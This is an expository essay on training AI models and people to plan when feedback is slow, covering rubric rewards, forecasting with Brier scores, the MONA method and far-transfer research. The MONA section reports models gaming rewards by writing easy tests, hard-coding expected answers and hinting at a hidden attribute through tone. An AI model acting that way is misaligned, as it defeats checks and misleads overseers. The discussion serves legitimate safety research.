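If the medical research group's programme A had become a published paper, the question might be how to detect the disease early. "The plan aims at early detection" would be a worthless criterion, since any paraphrase of the question would meet it. A better criterion would be "The plan tests the marker in blood people gave before they had symptoms", because the question doesn't mention such blood and the model has to think of it.

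Wang and colleagues built 20,000 such tasks from papers in computer science, physics and economics, and trained small models on the computer-science tasks in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of the model is given the criteria. A second copy, without the criteria, writes a plan and learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each next word. This provides a training signal for every word, whereas a rubric score gives one number for the whole plan. The second stage is GRPO with a reward based on the rubric.

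For Qwen3-8B, the average score on five benchmarks was:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.7 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 32.8 |
| GRPO only | 35.9 |
| Both stages | 38.6 |

On the machine-learning benchmark from Goel and colleagues, the score rose from 20.3 to 23.5. Wang and colleagues also compared training data by having a language model pick the best of three plans, each from a different version of the smallest model. It chose the plan from the version trained on PaperGym's tasks 58% of the time, the one from the version trained on another set of science rubrics 28%, and the one from the untrained version 14%.

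These results don't show that hiding the criteria caused the improvement, because the two sets of rubrics differ in other ways. In one of the paper's own experiments, a small model scored 13.2 on the benchmark for new methods after the first stage of training with criteria based on the question alone, 12.3 with criteria based on the answer, and 14.2 with both. If predictable criteria were the main problem, the criteria based on the question alone should have scored lowest. They may still be useful because a good plan has to meet the question's requirements, and this is worth checking even when the criterion is obvious.

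The evaluation also depends heavily on one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the criteria, estimated how many of them the question revealed, and scored the plans on the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report no comparison by human experts, and nobody carried out the plans.

### Good planning, or the look of a published plan?

Some evidence suggests that training with rubric-based rewards improves more than style. Goel and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the reference solutions. It copied their style, even starting with the same word, but did not follow explicit requirements in the goals. The share of criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. When trained with rubric rewards instead, the same model met 29.7%.

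The reference solutions summarise methods that had worked well enough to publish, but they met only 24.1% of the criteria and scored lower than the trained model's untested plans. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details. That is probably right, but it means a plan's score depends much more on how fully the plan is written out than on whether its method works.

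Goals taken from papers also give the model the benefit of hindsight. One goal is to design an experiment to test whether training a language model on solutions with mistakes and corrections helps it solve school maths problems. Someone had to think of that idea first, but the model is given it. Goel and colleagues intentionally leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. A model trained this way could learn to plan programme A in detail without learning anything about whether to choose it over programme B.

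The most serious gap is that failed projects rarely become papers. Suppose ten groups carry out equally careful plans, and only the two whose main assumption turns out to be true publish their results. A model trained on those two papers can learn what a careful plan looks like, but not which kinds of assumptions tend to fail, because the eight failures are missing. Funders have many proposals for projects that failed, and rubrics based on what went wrong in those projects might teach a model something that published papers can't.

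### Rewarding forecasts of real events

Invented results don't help train a forecaster, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. Engineers can avoid waiting for results by asking the model about past events and hiding all later news. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model came out in July 2025 and its forecasts were for August 2025 onwards, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

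The model answers each question on several dates. Each time, it searches the news articles available by that date and gives a probability for every possible answer. Its reward is the negative Brier score, minus small penalties for formatting errors. The model can therefore learn several things from one event, such as how confident to be in November and how much to change its forecast after news in December.

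Ye and colleagues tested the model on 230 later events. The answer it gave the highest probability was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Because many of the questions have more than two possible answers, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which supplied them, adds up the squared errors for all the answers. Scores can range from 0 to 2. The untrained model did only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over the answers, which would have scored 0.771. Further tests showed that the trained model was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

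Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can push forecasts away from the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score more if the event doesn't happen, because the error is larger. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the model learns too little from cases where the event doesn't happen. By their formula for large groups, training would push the forecast towards about 84%. They therefore subtract the group's average reward but don't divide. In their experiments, dividing made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

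Using the Brier score as the only reward can also teach a model not to guess. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions without answer options. With only the Brier score as a reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A correct guess made with low confidence earned hardly more than no guess. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. A planner rewarded only for accurate probabilities might similarly stick to safe plans whose results are easy to predict.

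Training can also use questions whose answers are not yet known. *FutureWorld* (2026) has a model forecast upcoming events, rewards it once the outcomes are known, and reports improvement over eight consecutive days of training.

These methods don't work for forecasts very far into the future. A past event is safe to use only if it happened after the model's training data ended. Training a model on three-year forecasts would therefore require one whose knowledge stops at least three years ago, and such a model would be far behind current ones. Even for shorter forecasts, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of news questions has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

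### Rewarding each step by where it seems to lead

An overseer can also judge a plan one step at a time, as it unfolds. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this mainly as a safety measure. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take an early step that makes later rewards easy to collect. MONA removes that credit and replaces it with an overseer's estimate, made straight away, of how useful the step will be:

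- ordinary training: choose *aₜ* to maximise *rₜ* + *rₜ₊₁* + *rₜ₊₂* + …
- MONA: choose *aₜ* to maximise *rₜ* + approval of *aₜ*

*aₜ* is the action at step *t* and *rₜ* is the reward at that step. Since approval doesn't depend on the final result, an overseer could reward a decision in month four of a three-year programme without waiting for the programme to end.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

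The model could exploit this. If asked for a program that recognises prime numbers, it could test only numbers that aren't prime, such as 4, 6, 8 and 9. All the tests would be correct, but a program that always returns "no" would pass them.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the model no credit for the program's later success when it wrote the tests. This lowered the measured reward but produced better programs. The overseer didn't have to notice the trick, because training no longer rewarded the model for setting it up.

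MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the same experiment, the model could still write a program that simply lists the expected answers to its tests. The invented results in the later plans from Goel and colleagues are another one-step trick, because the model wrote the whole plan in one step and got its reward immediately. MONA had no later reward to cut off.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on what happens next. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality helped predict the right decision. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each rewrite on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its writing.

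MONA can make a model less capable, because the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate.

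The research group has no final reward to give up during the three years, so using MONA would sacrifice less than it does in Go. But the training would depend entirely on the overseer's foresight. In a small grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and found that the larger the errors, the more steps of later reward the program had to take into account to do well. An overseer choosing between programmes A and B would probably make large errors too, and the later rewards that could make up for them would be years away.

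## Does skill gained with fast feedback carry over to slow problems?

When results take years and no overseer can reliably judge the plan, people usually practise, or train AI models, on tasks that are quicker and easier to check. Arnold's students solve puzzles with known answers, and AI companies train models on maths and code that a program can check in seconds. Both hope the skill will transfer to slower work. Psychologists call transfer "near" when the tasks are alike and "far" when they are not. Going from puzzles to a three-year medical programme would be very far transfer, and psychologists have looked hard for far transfer without finding much.

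### Chess, music and memory

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled experiments on three activities that many people recommend as general mental training. Chess lessons raised children's scores in school subjects and reasoning tests by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, and music lessons raised them by 0.16. Exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, raised children's scores on other kinds of task by 0.12. With an effect of 0.12, the average trained child scores higher than about 55% of untrained children.

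In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet argue that even these figures are too high. The effects shrank towards zero in studies whose control group also took up a new activity. Hardly any of the chess studies had such a group, so extra attention or excitement could explain much of the benefit. Memory training did help with similar memory tasks, which is near transfer.

None of this research measured planning directly. But chess players spend much of their time planning moves, and if months of chess barely help with other subjects, a few days of puzzles may not help much with a research programme.

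According to a commenter under *Rationality Research Report*, Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander argue in *Surfaces and Essences*, their book about analogy, that laboratory studies of transfer test people who have only a shallow grasp of what they just learned. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. The readers then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 30% thought of it unprompted, and about 75% did after a hint that the story might help.

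On this view, experts carry deep structures from one field to another all the time. The commenter's example is an economist who hears about an odd situation and immediately sees supply and demand in it.

This objection is convincing against experiments that teach someone a story in five minutes. It is weaker against studies of chess lessons that last for months, although a child who has played for one school year is no expert either. The evidence about experts is mostly anecdotal. An economist who sees supply and demand in a hospital's waiting list also won't necessarily make a better plan for the hospital. Even if Hofstadter and Sander are right, their argument gives little support to short courses, because people would first need years to get to know a subject well.

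### Is there a general method to learn?

Arnold doesn't promise to make people more intelligent, only to teach habits that help with unfamiliar problems. The commenter who thought such habits are of little use without knowledge of the field guessed that about 95% of a program for finding a field's subskills would consist of details about that field, and that improving the other 5% would soon stop helping. The commenter also argued that most scientific discoverers were lucky to be interested in the right thing at the right time, and that many were badly wrong about other important questions. Good general principles might prevent the worst mistakes without producing more great discoveries.

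Arnold replied that some questions are useful almost everywhere, such as what the goal is, what its main inputs are, and which resources grow over time. Arnold accepted the account of how science normally works, but doubted that working this way would solve the problems of AI safety in time.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The medical research group can ask in one minute what the main inputs to programme A are, but it needs to know a lot about the disease to see that old blood samples matter more than new patients. The 5% is still valuable if people who have the knowledge often forget to ask. Arnold suspects that this is common, and that senior researchers know most of the general principles but don't always keep them in mind.

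Arnold expects planning habits to work like arithmetic, which doesn't improve unrelated skills but can be used wherever there are quantities. If so, the results on chess and music are less discouraging, since they mostly concern general ability. But people still have to notice when a habit applies, and most of the readers in Gick and Holyoak's study didn't until they got a hint. A reminder at the right moment might therefore help more than further practice. Arnold planned a one- or two-week course followed by weekly sessions for six to twelve months.

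Another critic questioned the purpose of the Baba Is You exercise, arguing that if people are bad at solving complicated levels on the first try, they should arrange their work so that they don't have to. Scientists make progress by trying things, noticing regularities and developing intuitions. Beginners at chess clubs are strict about the rule that a player who touches a piece must move it, but strong players in friendly games happily move the pieces around to show each other what could happen.

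This is good advice for the research group, because testing a few stored samples is easier and more reliable than thinking harder about whether the marker exists. Planning is still necessary, since someone has to think of testing the stored samples. The critic accepted that every plan depends on some prediction. People may also be unable to avoid having only one attempt where a mistake would be irreversible, as some researchers fear with advanced AI.

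### From maths to planning

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, expected early on that training AI systems by trial and error on real tasks with long feedback loops would be very difficult. He thought developers would probably teach them to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops instead, and the systems would then apply that skill to tasks with long ones. AI companies have since done the short-feedback training on a huge scale. For the systems to apply the skill as Ngo expected, it has to carry over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, and from short tasks to long ones.

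Researchers have tested whether maths training helps with planning puzzles, which are at least a different kind of task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems, and trained a second copy of one model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The planning tests include ACPBench, which asks questions about actions and plans, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation, and BoxNet, in which the model directs several agents that move coloured boxes to their targets.

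| Score (%) | Before | After maths | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench, Qwen3-14B | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| ACPBench, Gemma 3 12B | 69.3 | 65.0 | – |
| BoxNet, Qwen3-14B | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| BoxNet, Gemma 3 12B | 9.1 | 7.3 | – |

The same training made one model better at both planning tests and the other, Gemma, worse. Gemma also improved much less at maths, so it may have had less skill to carry over.

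Part of Qwen's improvement probably has little to do with planning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had earlier trained the same model on maths, and its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The two teams' final scores are almost equal, but their scores for the same untrained model differ by 44 points. An untrained model often fails to answer in the form a test expects, so its score depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and read the answers. Maths training may have fixed much of this formatting problem. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, it also raised Qwen's score on questions about a passage of text from 11.8 to 53.6, and school maths is very unlikely to have improved the model's reading that much.

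Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen to imitate a stronger model's maths solutions. These copies scored 68.6 and 69.3 on ACPBench, slightly better than the copy trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have a special advantage for planning. The reinforcement learning copy did better on nearly all the other tests.

To explain why results vary so much, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after maths training on 240 maths, science and coding questions. In 16 attempts at a question, it used an average of 3.2 different strategies before training and 2.7 afterwards. They argue that training makes a model favour whatever worked on the training problems. Its performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there and worsens if the task needs one that training has made rarer. Maths training could therefore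 help or harm planning with poor feedback. Checking each step is useful almost anywhere, but a model that has only seen problems with a single, certain answer may learn to stop looking once it finds one.

### From maths to judgement

Questions about law, medicine and finance are closer to the judgements that planners make than maths or coding problems are. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11 percentage points on maths tests and 6 on coding tests, but lost 0.3 points on tests that rely on knowledge of fields such as law and medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on maths or code again lowered its scores on the knowledge tests.

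These results count against Ngo's expectation less than they seem to. A model that doesn't know a legal rule can't reason its way to the answer, and maths training doesn't teach law. The questions also have definite answers, so they don't show how the models would do on work that nobody can check. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other domains reliably helped on easier tests but did little or nothing for harder ones. This is more worrying for long-range planning, because planning a research programme is surely one of the harder tasks.

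There is much less evidence about open-ended work. A model trained with rubrics on medical papers also wrote higher-scoring plans for machine learning, but the graders used the same general guidelines in both fields. METR found that newer models are improving on tasks that need human judgement. This might be transfer from maths and code, or developers might now be training on similar tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a reason not to infer transfer from rapid progress on benchmarks. Progress sped up on three of its four measures after models that reason before answering appeared, and was two to three times as fast among those models as among others. But these three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, on unusual machine-learning problems,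 showed no acceleration. On that measure, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools, so it has far less feedback. This fits the idea that models improved most where they can try repeatedly, although the measure covers only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared.

### From one environment to another

Training in a single environment mostly teaches a model about that environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in each of five environments, including an online shop, household tasks and a crafting game. Averaged over the ten trained models, scores rose by about 46 points in the training environment and by about 3 points in the other four. After one model trained in a simple grid world, its shopping score fell from 29 to 10.

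Skill did carry over to harder tasks in the same environment. One model that practised only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17 to 78. Xi and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how similar the environments are in the knowledge they require, what the model sees and the actions it can take. They also found that training on a mixture of environments gave good results in all of them. That supports Arnold's decision to make practice problems as different from one another as possible, but good scores on the five environments used in training aren't evidence of how a model would do in a new one.

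The reward that works best on the training task may also be a poor choice for transfer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models of three sizes on TravelPlanner and tested them on questions they could answer by searching Wikipedia. For the largest model, rewarding every condition an itinerary met produced the highest share of valid travel plans, 63%, but it lowered the model's score on the questions from 41.9 to 36.7. Giving credit only when an itinerary met all the conditions of a given type produced 59% valid plans and a score of 42.9 on the questions.

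In the smallest model, the reward that was best for travel planning was the worst for transfer to a new task, but in the middle-sized model it was the best for both. An engineer therefore can't choose a reward for transfer from training results alone. The new task was looking up facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice at planning trips helps with other kinds of planning.

### From short tasks to long ones

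Another alignment researcher, replying to Ngo, listed ways a model that can plan over 100 days might learn to plan over 10,000. It could make short-term predictions and chain them together. If it had learned to group hours into days and days into weeks, it could go on to months and years. Or it could gather money and influence now, and make a new 99-day plan tomorrow. Training over steadily longer periods would also eliminate ways of reasoning that work only over short ones. The researcher didn't find this reassuring, because a model could extend its planning in these ways while pursuing the wrong goals.

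*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a system can in principle learn to reach distant goals by practising on nearby ones, and demonstrates this in simulated control tasks. For example, if the best route to the airport goes through the station, someone who knows how to get to the station already knows how to start the journey to the airport.

This works only if the traveller knows that the route goes through the station, and if the best step towards a near goal is also a step towards the distant one. The second condition did not hold in the simulated service company, where keeping labour cheap helped only in the short run.

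Language models show some transfer to longer tasks, but it fades quickly. Motwani and colleagues tested their chained maths problems on chains longer than those used in training:

| Problems in chain | Untrained | Trained on chains of up to two | Trained on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1% | 28.6% | trained at this length |
| 4 | 6.7% | 12.1% | trained at this length |
| 5 | 3.6% | 6.3% | trained at this length |
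| 6 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The model trained on chains of up to five problems also improved on some unrelated tasks. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 23% to 47%, while a copy trained on single problems fell to 12%, so practice with dependent steps seems to have taught it something that ordinary maths practice did not. Motwani and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions well, so it is less likely that the model only learned how to present its answers. However, the chain-trained model's scores on a geometry test and a simulation game fell slightly.

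Going from five problems to eight is a much smaller step than going from an afternoon to three years. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer, so researchers can't safely extrapolate from such a table. All these chains also end in a definite answer, and the model never has to decide what to do when its information is incomplete.

### What a fair test would need

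A convincing test of transfer would need problems from domains that the learners haven't practised. People who don't know the training should write the problems, as Arnold wanted for the workshops. Arnold quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers it obvious that whoever teaches a skill shouldn't also certify it.

The control group should get an equal amount of practice at something else. For people, this guards against the enthusiasm and attention that inflated the results for chess. For AI models, it separates better planning from learning how to answer tests. Learning how to answer tests may account for much of Qwen's gain on ACPBench. Finally, researchers should compare the groups on real outcomes that arrive long after training.

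| | Unfamiliar domain | Test from outside | Control practised something else | Delayed real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best music and memory studies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-hour forecasting course | Partly | Yes | No | Partly: answers within months |
| Trials with company founders | No | Yes: the market | Yes | Partly: about a year |
| Arnold's workshops | Yes | No | No | Only participants' own estimates |
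| Rubric training on research plans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: each model practised elsewhere | No |
| Motwani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No study in the table meets all four. A full test with people would be large, but not unreasonably so. Suppose a funder gives 580 new project leaders 40 hours of training each, randomly assigning half to practise planning on unfamiliar puzzles and half to take an equally demanding course in a subject such as scientific writing. Outside examiners then test everyone on problems from fields that neither course covered. Three years later, the funder compares the two groups' project success rates. With 290 people in each group, it could reliably detect a rise from 20% to 30%. It would also learn whether the examiners' scores had predicted success. If they had, later researchers might be able to use such scores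 instead of waiting three years.

Engineers could do something similar with copies of one model, giving each the same amount of training on different tasks. People would then carry out the copies' plans without knowing which copy wrote them. The models would be obsolete by the time the results arrived, but the results would still show whether each kind of training had worked. Engineers would need to repeat each kind of training on several copies, because hundreds of plans from one copy would show only how well that copy plans.

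Following up the existing trials with founders would be a cheaper start, because the researchers have already assigned the training at random. Many founders eventually start another company, often in a different industry, so a follow-up could compare how the two groups' later companies do. If a third of the 759 founding teams tried again, there would be about 125 in each group, enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to about 36%. The researchers would also have to track the founders who don't try again, because the training may affect who does.
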